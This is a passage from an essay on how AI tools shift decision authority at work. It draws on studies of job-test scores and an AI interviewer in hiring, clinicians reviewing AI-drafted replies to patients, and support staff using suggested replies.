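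If the finding carries over, experienced staff will often override wrong output from an assistant or agent when they have evidence from outside the software. A support worker who has read the customer's order before she sees a draft can notice that the refund amount is wrong. If she knows the order only through the draft, her experience will help much less. Longer outputs also contain more to check, and clinicians miss errors in AI-drafted replies even when they have the patient's record. Experience alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether staff will catch an error. An employer would also need to know what they look at before they approve the output, and for how long.

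## Hiring managers, test scores and AI interviewers

Hiring allows a closer comparison than the previous cases because researchers have studied both a prediction tool and a generative AI system in that setting. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied managers who received a test score for each applicant. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied recruiters who received recordings of interviews that an AI system had conducted. In both studies, a person decided whom to hire for entry-level service jobs with high turnover.

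### A test score for every applicant

Hoffman and colleagues used records covering 15 client firms of a company that sells job tests. The figures come from the 2017 working-paper version. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm gave each applicant a colour, based on which answers had predicted good performance in the past. Green meant high potential (48% of applicants), yellow moderate (32%) and red the lowest (20%).

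Before their employers introduced the test, HR managers relied on résumés and interviews. Afterwards they also saw each applicant's colour rating, which their employers encouraged them to consider, but they could still hire whomever they preferred. Hoffman and colleagues learned this from the testing company and did not observe the managers' authority directly. In at least one firm, the HR manager only endorsed a candidate and another manager made the final decision.

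The median worker stayed 99 days, including several weeks of paid training, so the main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Locations adopted the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare hires made with and without it, adjusting for location and hiring date. The test lengthened stays by just over 25% and raised the share of hires who lasted a year by 7.5 percentage points.

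Managers were free to ignore the colour throughout, so the firms made this gain without taking the decision away from them. How much more could the firms have gained by taking it away?

### Managers who made more exceptions

Hoffman and colleagues call it an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. To compare managers fairly, they divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and number of jobs.

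Suppose a manager has ten green and five yellow applicants for three jobs, and hires two greens and a yellow. Eight greens go unhired, so the yellow hire counts as eight exceptions. The most she could have made is 30, by hiring three yellows and no greens, so her exception rate is 8/30, or 27%. The average in the study was 22%.

Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter. Introducing the test also helped less at locations with higher exception rates. By the study's estimates, stays became about 26% longer at a location with an average rate, about 9% longer at one a standard deviation above average, and about 45% longer at one a standard deviation below.

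### Why shorter stays suggest bias or error

A manager might make an exception because she knows something the test missed, or because she is drawn to qualities that do not matter for the job. Hoffman and colleagues represent this with a simple formula for what she gains from hiring an applicant:

$$U = (1-k)a + kb$$

Here *a* is the applicant's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that appeals to the manager, and *k* is the weight she puts on it. She cannot observe *a* exactly and has only the colour and her own impression from the interview and résumé. That impression may be more or less accurate.

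If *k* is zero, she makes an exception only when her impression is good enough to outweigh the colour, so her exceptions improve her hires. A higher *k* leads to more exceptions and worse hires. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions only because they knew better. The researchers concluded that managers often made exceptions because of bias or error. The formula does not separate bias from error, since *b* covers both a preference for people who share the manager's hobbies and overconfidence in her reading of an interview.

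One weak point in the inference is that the data recorded hires but not job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned down an offer would appear to have made an exception. Undesirable workplaces might have more such refusals and also lose staff faster. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where refusals are a less likely explanation.

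The green applicants may also have been weak in ways that the manager could see but the data didn't show. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at higher-scoring applicants whom a manager passed over but who joined in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate is imprecise. The check is helpful but incomplete because it leaves out applicants the firm never hired, who may have been worse.

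Another possibility is that managers accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. But the study found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired faster workers, based on data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires.

Still, nobody randomly assigned managers to follow the test more or less closely. A manager who makes many exceptions may also be bad at explaining the job to applicants, which would shorten stays whomever she hired. The study gives good evidence that superior knowledge did not explain most of the pattern, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a firm removed managers' discretion, because no firm in its comparisons did so.

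Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit exceptions, particularly for managers who make many, or give managers more feedback on how their hires turn out. They warn that limits could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of those who judge well. They also caution that a manager's judgement may be worth more in complex jobs, or when she goes on to supervise the people she hires. If their results extend to later tools, better information should improve decisions more when the employer limits people's freedom to set it aside.

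### An AI interviewer and a human decision

Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the remaining 13,396 applicants choose.

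The AI interviewer was a language model connected to speech software. It spoke to applicants by phone and told them that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. It followed the same guide as the human recruiters, which allowed follow-up questions. Applicants who completed the interview took a test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter then reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results, rated the interview from 1 to 3, and decided whether the applicant was good enough for an offer.

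The recruiter who made the decision had also interviewed the applicant, except when the AI conducted the interview.

| Outcome, as a share of everyone assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

PSG's own recruiters had not expected this. In a survey, only 15% predicted more offers after AI interviews and 13% predicted better retention.

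The 17% gain in retention came from more people starting work. Among those who started, 82% were still there after a month in both groups (626 of 763 after human interviews, and 2,172 of 2,653 after AI interviews). Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% improvement in retention among people who had accepted an offer and started, but in the paper that figure applies to everyone who had accepted an offer, including those who never started. Hoffman and colleagues measured how long people stayed once hired. The nearest equivalent here is retention among people who started, and AI interviews made no difference to it.

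Still, PSG made more offers with no detectable fall in quality in the first month. A revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the result comes from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Jabarian also accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment ended, although he and Henkel had registered the study in advance.

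Neither these outcomes nor the speed of hiring shows who decided. Among remote applicants who started work, the median time between interview and offer rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days when the AI conducted the interview. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the delay to recruiters taking longer to review the applications. But this interval includes the days an application spent waiting as well as the minutes a recruiter spent on it, so it cannot show that recruiters examined the AI's interviews more carefully.

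### How recruiters weighed interviews against tests

The better evidence on decision-making comes from applicants who walked into a recruitment site, because recruiters had to record interview ratings only for them. Jabarian and Henkel estimated how strongly each rating or test score predicted an offer, adjusting for the recruiter, the job and some applicant characteristics.

An interview rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10.0 percentage points after a human interview and by 7.1 points after an AI interview. For the language test, the equivalent figure rose from 11.5 points to 13.7, and for the analytical test it was about 3 points in both groups. Without the adjustments, the figure for the interview rating fell more sharply, from 9.1 points to 4.4.

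Jabarian and Henkel conclude that recruiters relied more on the independent test when they had not conducted the interview themselves. The fall was concentrated among recruiters who said in a survey that interviews mattered more than tests, which supports this conclusion.

However, recruiters also gave AI interviews a higher average rating (2.01, compared with 1.90), entirely because they gave more 2s and fewer 1s. A 2 may have covered a wider range of applicants after an AI interview, which would make it a weaker predictor of offers even if recruiters trusted the recording completely. The survey result makes distrust of the AI's interviews a reasonable explanation, but not the only one.

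### Who controls the evidence

The job test gave managers an extra signal at the approval step. A manager still held her own interview and could weigh the test's colour rating against what she had heard. The AI interviewer instead took over gathering evidence before approval. It made no recommendations, so recruiters had nothing to override, and an override rate would not have shown any change in their authority. Recruiters had the same formal right to decide whether they or the AI had conducted the interview.

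In Aghion and Tirole's account, however, her real authority depends on how much she knows about the case. A recruiter who conducts an interview can follow up an odd answer about why someone left their last job. If she instead hears that answer in a recording of an AI interview, and the AI didn't follow it up, she has to decide without knowing more. Whoever controls the evidence therefore has some real authority, even without ever proposing a decision. An assistant that frames the options for a manager has similar control.

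The evidence did change in the experiment. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. The recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the site. About 7% of the AI's interviews ended this way.

Applicants had to complete the interview before they could take the test and be considered for an offer, so ending an interview early amounted to a rejection. Interviewers therefore held a small decision right, which passed to the AI when it took over the interviews. The AI's interviews also ended early for new reasons. About 5% stopped because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and 7% because the system failed.

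Some control also moved from individual recruiters to their employer. The 131 recruiters in the study had considerable freedom to adapt their questions, whereas PSG controlled the conversational paths the AI followed. The 2026 version of the paper treats the resulting consistency as the AI's main advantage, because differences between interviewers add noise to the information recruiters use. This consistency also means that a badly chosen or missing question could affect thousands of applicants instead of one recruiter's applicants.

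The experiment cannot show exactly how many hiring decisions this changed, because each applicant had only one kind of interview. The offer rate rose by about one percentage point, so at least 1 in 100 applicants must have received a different decision because of who interviewed them. The true number could be much higher, since some applicants may have lost offers they would have received after a human interview while others gained them. If the two interviewers would have led to offers for entirely different people, the decision would have changed for 8.70% + 9.73% of applicants, or about 18 in 100. Narrowing this range would require further assumptions.

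The recruiters still had some protection, because they could listen to the full recording and the test gave them information that the AI had not gathered. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) note in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that employers now widely use algorithms to assess interview answers, which moves the judgement of the evidence to software too.

An interview tool can also affect which applicants reach the recruiter. In a separate recruitment study, *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), only about a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview completed it. Those who did may have wanted the job more, so a recruiter could see stronger candidates even if the interview revealed little about them.

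At PSG, 78% of the applicants who could choose their interviewer picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human. The choice was therefore evidence about the applicant, but recruiters handling remote applications could not see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned to it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who modeled what would happen if firms took the choice into account. Firms would hire more accurately, and weaker applicants would do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. If firms ignored the choice, they would hire more people overall, including more poor matches.

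### Does the job-test result predict the interview result?

If the finding about exceptions also applies to AI interviews, the interviews should have helped least where recruiters most often went against applicants' test scores, and PSG would have gained more if it had limited recruiters' freedom to do so. The experiment tested neither prediction. Recruiters had the same discretion whether a person or an AI conducted the interview, so the results show only that some gain was possible without new limits, as with the job test.

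One result does fit the idea that recruiters trust their own impressions too much. Recruiters gave more weight to the language test after AI interviews than after human ones, and 68% of their offers after AI interviews led to someone starting work, compared with 65% after human interviews. But the AI also covered more topics and rejected fewer people during the interview, and any of these changes could explain the improvement.

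PSG's records would allow a closer test because they link offers, test scores and later employment to individual recruiters. Of these recruiters, 61 handled at least 25 applications with human interviews and at least 25 with AI interviews. Jabarian and Henkel used the records to show that recruiters who made more offers after human interviews also made more after AI interviews. The records could also be used to test whether recruiters who often favoured applicants with low test scores gained less from the AI interviews.

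This would improve on the job-test study because PSG recorded offers, so an applicant turning one down could not be mistaken for a recruiter making an exception. PSG also assigned applicants to recruiters in rotation, which should make the recruiters' applicant pools more alike. But the definition of an exception would have to change. In the job-test study, a yellow applicant who was hired took a place that a green applicant could have had. PSG's recruiters judged each applicant against a minimum standard, so an offer to someone with a low score did not displace anyone.

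Only an experiment that varied recruiters' discretion could settle the matter. An employer could randomly assign some applicants to a recruiter's judgement and others to a fixed rule based on their scores, with human and AI interviewers in each group. The rule would probably do relatively better after AI interviews, because a recruiter who conducted the interview may well know things that aren't in the record, while one who only reviewed a recording has much less private knowledge that a rule would leave out. She may still interpret the recording better than any rule could, but the employer can check that by comparing her choices with the rule's.

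## Clinicians and AI-drafted replies to patients

Software that drafts replies to patients proposes an answer, including medical advice, and a clinician decides whether to use it. PSG's AI interviewer, by contrast, gathered evidence but never suggested whom to hire. Hospitals began piloting the drafting software in 2023. Their record systems log each click, so researchers know a good deal about how often clinicians accept a draft, but less about how often they notice that a draft is wrong.

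### From the patient's message to the reply

Many patients write to their doctors through a portal, a secure messaging service linked to their electronic patient record. Most of the pilots used Epic's record system, with drafts by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system at a university hospital in the Netherlands. A smaller model sorted each message into one of four categories: general questions, results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then received the message, a prompt (written instructions) specific to that category, and selected facts from the record, such as the patient's age and allergies. When clinicians opened the message, they saw the draft beside it, with buttons to start from the draft or write a blank reply.

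She could also leave the message unanswered. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 80% of messages at a large New York health system received no reply, although the software had drafted one for each.

The Dutch system did not let clinicians send a draft immediately, and the hospital required them to review every reply first. Clinicians therefore kept the formal right to approve each reply, and they sent it themselves. In Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026), Tim Burdick of Dartmouth Health, a family physician who studies these tools, says he does not foresee portals that respond without a clinician's review.

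The software did much of the proposing, and the people who wrote its prompts indirectly shaped what it proposed. At the Dutch hospital, a team of medical and technical experts wrote one set of prompts for all 14 specialties and finalized it before launch. Clinicians using the drafts had no access to the prompts.

A draft can include specific medical advice. When a Dutch patient with norovirus was due to send in a stool sample, the draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician's reply advised four weeks and added that a high result might lead to further tests. If she had sent the draft unchanged, the software would in effect have set the date.

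### How often clinicians start from a draft

The 20% rate from a 2023 Stanford pilot is now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use it as a reference point. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises that pilot and several others. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) describes a larger pilot that covered 13 specialties and included support staff. The most recent rate comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study of errors in drafts at Stanford.

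| Setting | People or messages | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, July–August 2023 | 162 clinicians | Replies started from the draft, averaged across clinicians | 20% |
| New York, October 2023–August 2024 | 75 professionals | Choices to start from the draft, where one was shown | 19.4% |
| 13 specialties, August 2023–July 2024 | 323 clinicians and support staff | Mean rate of draft use | 38% (clinicians 43%, scheduling staff 33%) |
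| Dutch hospital, March–June 2024 | 919 replies by 100 clinicians | Replies started from the draft | 58% |
| Dutch hospital, same replies | 919 replies by 100 clinicians | Replies that also kept at least 10% of the draft's wording | 25% |
| Stanford, October 2024–January 2025 | 1,570 answered messages in 11 specialties | Drafts used | 8% |

The two Dutch rows describe the same replies. Clinicians started from the draft 529 times, but 302 of those replies matched less than 10% of the draft's wording. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that some clinicians had clicked the wrong button and then deleted the text. But on a second measure, these 302 replies had a median word overlap of 58% with their drafts, compared with 16% for replies written from scratch. Some clinicians probably relied on the draft more than the 10% cut-off implies, so the share of replies that drew on a draft is between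 25% and 58%.

NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that New York clinicians used the draft in 19.4% of cases "where a draft was shown". That rate must be close to a share of the messages that clinicians answered. If it also counted the 80% that nobody answered, almost every reply would have started from a draft, but the researchers compared those replies with many written from scratch. If the rate is a share of replies, clinicians used only about 4% of all the drafts that the software produced (19.4% of 20%).

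The 2023 Stanford figure also depends on how it was averaged, because it gives a clinician with ten replies the same weight as one with two hundred. On average, clinicians there had drafts available for 59.4 replies and used 8.6 of those drafts, a pooled rate of about 14%. This rate is fairer to compare with the 8% in the later Stanford sample, although the later study covered many more specialties and the difference doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians had lost interest.

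### Why the rates differ

Some of the variation comes from who took part. Stanford enrolled everyone in the chosen departments unless they opted out. The Dutch hospital gave drafts only to clinicians who had completed an online course, and they answered an average of about nine messages each in 16 weeks. Because these clinicians had signed up and used the tool so little, they may well have been trying it out.

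Use of drafts varied by role, but not in a consistent direction. In the 13-specialty pilot, clinicians used drafts more than scheduling staff did. Among Stanford's primary care staff in 2023, clinical pharmacists started 44% of their replies from drafts, compared with 15% for physicians and other senior practitioners and 11% for nurses. In gastroenterology, the nurses' rate was 29%. These groups answer different kinds of messages, so the gaps do not show that one profession trusts software more than another.

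The Dutch specialties varied even more widely. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of their replies and oncologists in 21%. Gynaecologists started from it in 69%, but kept a tenth or more of its text in only 27% of those replies. Nephrologists started from it less often (44%), but kept a tenth or more in 67% of those replies. The same four prompts generated the drafts for every specialty, and they may have suited some specialties' questions better than others.

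Better prompts seem to help a little. In New York, use rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, as the hospital refined its prompts. In another pilot, described by Hu and colleagues, new prompts led to fewer "thumbs down" ratings but no more use. Use there later rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, after 17 nurses had joined the 27 physicians. A hospital that reported only the overall rate might have attributed this increase to the software rather than to the change in users. Neither before-and-after comparison can separate the effect of the prompts from that of growing familiarity with the tool.

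Clinicians also had good reasons to reject many drafts. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* assessed 139 drafts on general matters and found shortcomings in how 37% gathered information and how 40% delivered it. The model had access to the patient's medications but not the clinic notes. English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024) studied a pilot in Colorado in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*. According to Hu and colleagues, staff in that pilot used 12% of drafts, and adding the doctor's most recent assessment and plan to the prompt made some replies more useful.

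Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with the replies clinicians would have liked to send. They asked experienced clinicians to write replies without the usual time pressure, then checked how much of each reply a model's draft already contained. Drafts from three small models with no special preparation contained 26% of the clinicians' content on average, and only 7% of what the models wrote matched the clinicians' replies. Training the models on past replies raised the share of their writing that matched to 15%, but lowered the share of the clinicians' content they covered to 16%.

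The models were especially weak at asking patients questions. In an example Patient Care gives from the same research, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she still felt sick. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Editing the draft would not have produced that question, and a physician who writes a new reply in such a case is using her authority sensibly.

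Seegmiller and colleagues did not observe clinicians using drafts, so their results don't add to the evidence on how often clinicians use them. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In the live pilots among them, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use before sending them. The data on live use described here end in January 2025 and mostly involve GPT-4, so clinicians may accept drafts from newer models more often.

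### Time saved and time spent

In New York, clinicians took a median of 331 seconds to respond when they started from an AI draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch, a difference of about 7%. But they chose when to use drafts, and may have used them for easier messages that would have taken less time anyway.

The time saved also has to make up for the time spent reading drafts that nobody uses. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. The researchers could not tell how often people read drafts without using them.

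Reading even a few unused drafts could take more time than the drafts save. Out of 100 messages in New York, clinicians answered about 20 and started about four of those answers from a draft. Each of those four drafts saved 24 seconds, for a total of 96. If a message takes 20 seconds to read, its draft takes another 27. Reading the drafts attached to just four of the 80 unanswered messages would therefore take 108 seconds.

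In the Dutch logs, clinicians who kept a tenth or more of the draft took almost as long in total as those who started with a blank reply, at 153 and 157 seconds. They spent less time writing (a median of 74 seconds, compared with 88) but took longer to begin (53 seconds, compared with 34), presumably because they had more to read. Clinicians who started from a draft and then discarded most of it took 171 seconds in total.

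Support staff may gain more from drafts than clinicians do. In the 13-specialty pilot, using a draft saved support staff 23 seconds per message and clinicians three. The 2023 Stanford pilot found no change in time, but scores for workload and exhaustion fell among the clinicians who answered its surveys. Revising a reply can be less tiring for a doctor than writing one, even if it takes as long.

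These times don't show who decided what the patient read. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because it recorded both edits and times. Nine eye surgeons in India answered common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes from a GPT-4o draft that they could edit. They took an average of 52 seconds per answer from scratch and 28 seconds with a draft. But they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (24%), and those took an average of 50 seconds. Almost all of the time saved came from drafts that the surgeons approved unchanged.

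### Errors that physicians missed in a simulation

The logs cannot show whether a clinician who accepts a draft would have noticed a mistake in it. To test this, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit drafts for 18 patient messages, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

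Each of these errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of them and only one physician addressed all four. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that between 35% and 45% of physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited.

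Those figures also imply that editing is poor evidence of checking. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix the error, but only 7 to 9 of them sent the draft unedited. At least four physicians per draft therefore edited it and left the error in place. A hospital that used edits to measure oversight would have counted these physicians as checking the drafts.

Ninety per cent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention may have slipped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, attention could slip further in live use, where serious errors are probably rarer than the 22% in the exercise. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that physicians in an earlier study judged 7% of drafts unsafe to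 send unedited.

The simulation involved no real patients, and physicians may take more care when a real patient is waiting for an answer. All 20 physicians worked with drafts, so the simulation cannot show how many would have overlooked the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves. With 20 people and four errors, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the results are bad enough that modestly different percentages would not make the physicians look reliable as reviewers.

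Some evidence from real clinics is similar. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 patient visits in Kenya, where a language model commented on clinicians' notes. Clinicians did not follow every suggestion, and they left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. But a panel of physicians judged that the model had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. This tool advised clinicians on their own records and did not write to patients, so the similarity to the simulation is suggestive at most.

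### Choosing drafts and correcting them

At first sight, the results from Stanford are more reassuring. Chen and colleagues used a language model to look for errors in 1,570 drafts, giving it similar past messages and the replies clinicians had sent. They found 36 errors in the 132 drafts that clinicians used (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the 1,438 that clinicians discarded (0.69 per draft).

Both results can be true because clinicians can be fairly good at picking drafts and still be poor at correcting the ones they pick. Chen and colleagues compared the drafts clinicians picked with the ones they didn't, before any editing. Biro and colleagues asked physicians to work on every draft, which largely prevented them from skipping bad ones, and then counted the errors that remained.

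The model found about 65 errors per 100 drafts across all 1,570 Stanford drafts, and 27 per 100 among the drafts that clinicians used. If clinicians then missed two-thirds of the errors, as in the simulation, about 18 errors per 100 used drafts would reach patients. If they used every draft and missed the same share, about 43 per 100 would. These are rough estimates, and the real numbers would differ because the Stanford errors ranged from a cold tone to a missed emergency, while the simulation's were all serious. Still, choosing which drafts to use seems to keep more errors from patients than correcting them does.

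Hospitals should therefore be wary of treating a higher use rate as success. If managers pressed clinicians to start every reply from a draft, errors would rise from 27 towards 65 per 100 used drafts, even if the software stayed the same. Clinicians would then depend on the step that the simulated physicians did badly.

The kinds of error offer a partial explanation. Used drafts were less likely than discarded ones to give an incomplete answer, contain another patient's data or greet the patient by the wrong name. Clinicians can spot these faults quickly and then have good reason to start again. Used drafts were slightly more likely to fail to recommend urgent care or to omit advice on what to do if symptoms got worse. To notice an omission, a clinician has to work out what the reply should contain, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

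This explanation has limits. Missed recommendations for urgent care rose by 1.1 percentage points, which is one or two cases in 132 drafts and could easily be chance. The simulated physicians also missed a misspelt medicine that was visible on the screen. Clinicians may be less willing to use a draft with several visible errors but overlook a single one.

The gap between 0.27 and 0.69 may overstate how well clinicians select drafts, for two further reasons. A simple request, such as one for an appointment, is easy for the software to answer and for the clinician to approve, so some of the gap may reflect the choice of message more than the clinician's judgement of the draft. The model's error labels were also imperfect. In a check of 100 drafts, a physician found errors in 57 and the model in 36, and the two assigned exactly the same error labels to only half of the drafts. The model tended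 to miss errors of clinical reasoning and breaches of the clinic's usual procedures. A busy clinician is also likely to miss these, so the used drafts may have been worse than the 0.27 figure indicates.

Errors were not the main reason for discarding drafts. The model flagged errors in 307 of the 1,570 drafts, so even if clinicians discarded all of those, they also discarded at least 1,131 in which it found none. Some of these presumably had errors that the model missed, but many must have been too long, off the point or not what the clinician wanted to say.

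### Advice that is "not completely wrong"

A draft can also change a clinician's decision without containing an error. One of the eye surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' experiment normally told patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair. A draft said one week, and he left it in because it was "not completely wrong". Another surgeon worried that the drafts were changing how the doctors thought.

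The surgeon had formal authority over this answer, knew enough to reject it and could have changed it, but he approved advice that he would not have given. Unlike the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's account, he knew what he preferred. He let the proposal stand because the difference seemed too small to bother with. Someone who knows the case may therefore still lack real authority if every small correction takes effort.

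The patients may have been better off with the drafts. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. They rated seven of the draft-based answers as harmful, compared with 14 of the others. The answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, against 335 for those based on drafts, so they had less room for caveats. A hospital could reasonably prefer the drafts because of these ratings while recognising that they had shifted some of the advice away from its doctors.

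Some surgeons thought a hospital would welcome the shift. One said that one colleague might tell a patient to return the next day and another might say the next week, while the hospital would want them all to give the same answer. If AI drafts supplied that answer, whoever writes the AI's instructions would gain influence that individual staff had held, as with PSG's interview guide.

There is some evidence that clinicians keep more control over the medical content when they answer real patients. In examples from one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians kept the draft's pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest. In another pilot, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Neither result shows whether the edited advice matched what the physician would have written alone.

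### How far the earlier findings carry over

Boston's inspectors visited under a third of the restaurants that only an algorithm had recommended, and clinicians in most of the pilots used drafts at a broadly similar rate. People therefore often leave drafts unused, as they do rankings, even though having to write something else seemed likely to discourage them from rejecting a draft. This is probably because the replies are short. Dutch clinicians who started from a blank reply wrote a median of 34 words and took no longer than colleagues who revised a draft.

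The consequences look different, however. Boston's inspectors apparently gave up some of the benefit of better predictions, whereas the drafts that Stanford's clinicians skipped had more errors than those they used. Declining a draft was often good judgement, or at least harmless, so a low use rate alone doesn't show that a tool is wasted.

The finding that hotline workers in Allegheny County resisted wrong risk scores applies only partly to clinicians. Like those workers, clinicians have information from outside the software, including the patient's message and, in live use, the record. They seem to avoid many poor drafts, but physicians in the simulation approved a reply that ignored signs of a blood clot, even though they could read those signs in the patient's message.

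The difference may be that a risk score left the screener to work out her own account of the case, while a drafted reply already contains one. The physician can approve "it's probably a stomach bug" without asking what else would explain the child's symptoms. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by having physicians note their own answer before they see the draft. Such a test would be cheap and would show whether the missed errors come from the draft or from overwork.

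Drafts may also change who decides. According to TechTarget, the New York researchers observed that drafts allowed support staff to handle more of the messages that would otherwise go to physicians and nurse practitioners. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the draft brings medical knowledge to someone who lacks it, so the hospital can give that person the right to reply. This works well when the draft is correct, but support staff are less likely than a physician to know when it is wrong.

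## Customer-support staff, suggested replies and automated agents

Customer-support software first suggested replies that staff could ignore. Some firms then let it answer customers without an employee reading the reply first. Researchers have good data on suggested replies, but most figures on automated answers come from the firms themselves.

### How often staff followed suggestions

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small-business owners in the United States, in chats of about 40 minutes. The company introduced a drafting assistant, mainly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021. Because the company had a limited budget and could train only a few people at a time, members of the same team started at different times.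 The researchers compared the 1,636 workers who used the tool during the study with colleagues who did not yet have it.

The tool used GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT. The tool's developer trained the model further on the company's past chats and gave extra weight to chats by the best workers. Only the worker saw the suggested replies, and she could send, edit or ignore them.

On average, workers followed 38% of the suggestions. The developer counted a suggestion as followed if the worker copied it or typed something very similar. One suggestion was "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", which many workers would have written anyway, so the 38% may overstate the tool's influence.

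Workers with more than a year in the job followed 30% of suggestions at first, compared with 37% for those with under three months. Everyone then followed more of them, and the gap closed within five months. Workers may have learned that the suggestions were good. But the most skilled workers also followed more over time, even though their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly once they had the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these workers may have accepted an adequate reply rather than make the effort to write a better one. The eye surgeon who left a draft's one-week advice in place seems to have done the same.

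Staff at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, also used a newer model's suggestions selectively. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a four-week randomised experiment from early 2024 with 5,940 support workers, all in their first year. The 2,895 workers with the assistant saw a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution at the start of a chat. They used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats on average, but use varied widely between workers. Of those with the assistant, 17.9% never used a suggestion and 6.2% used one in every chat.

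When Alibaba's staff used a suggestion, they usually sent it unedited. Averaged over each worker's days, they sent an unedited suggestion in 21.9% of chats and an edited one in 7.0%. The unedited share rose during the experiment, while the edited share stayed about the same. The screen design may explain part of this difference, because staff could send a suggestion with one click but had to copy it into the chat box to edit it.

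Both studies also measured performance. Workers at the software company resolved 15% more problems per hour, and Alibaba's customers gave slightly higher ratings. Neither result shows who decided what to tell the customer.

### Requests for a manager as a measure of authority

Support staff "escalate" a case when they pass it to someone more senior. Front-line workers decide the cases they keep and supervisors decide the rest, so the escalation rate shows how far down the hierarchy a firm makes its decisions. An override rate doesn't measure this because it only compares the worker's decision with the tool's recommendation.

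Before the software company introduced its assistant, customers asked for a manager in about 6% of chats. That share then fell by almost a quarter, to about 4.5%. The fall seemed largest for less skilled and less experienced workers, although these estimates are imprecise.

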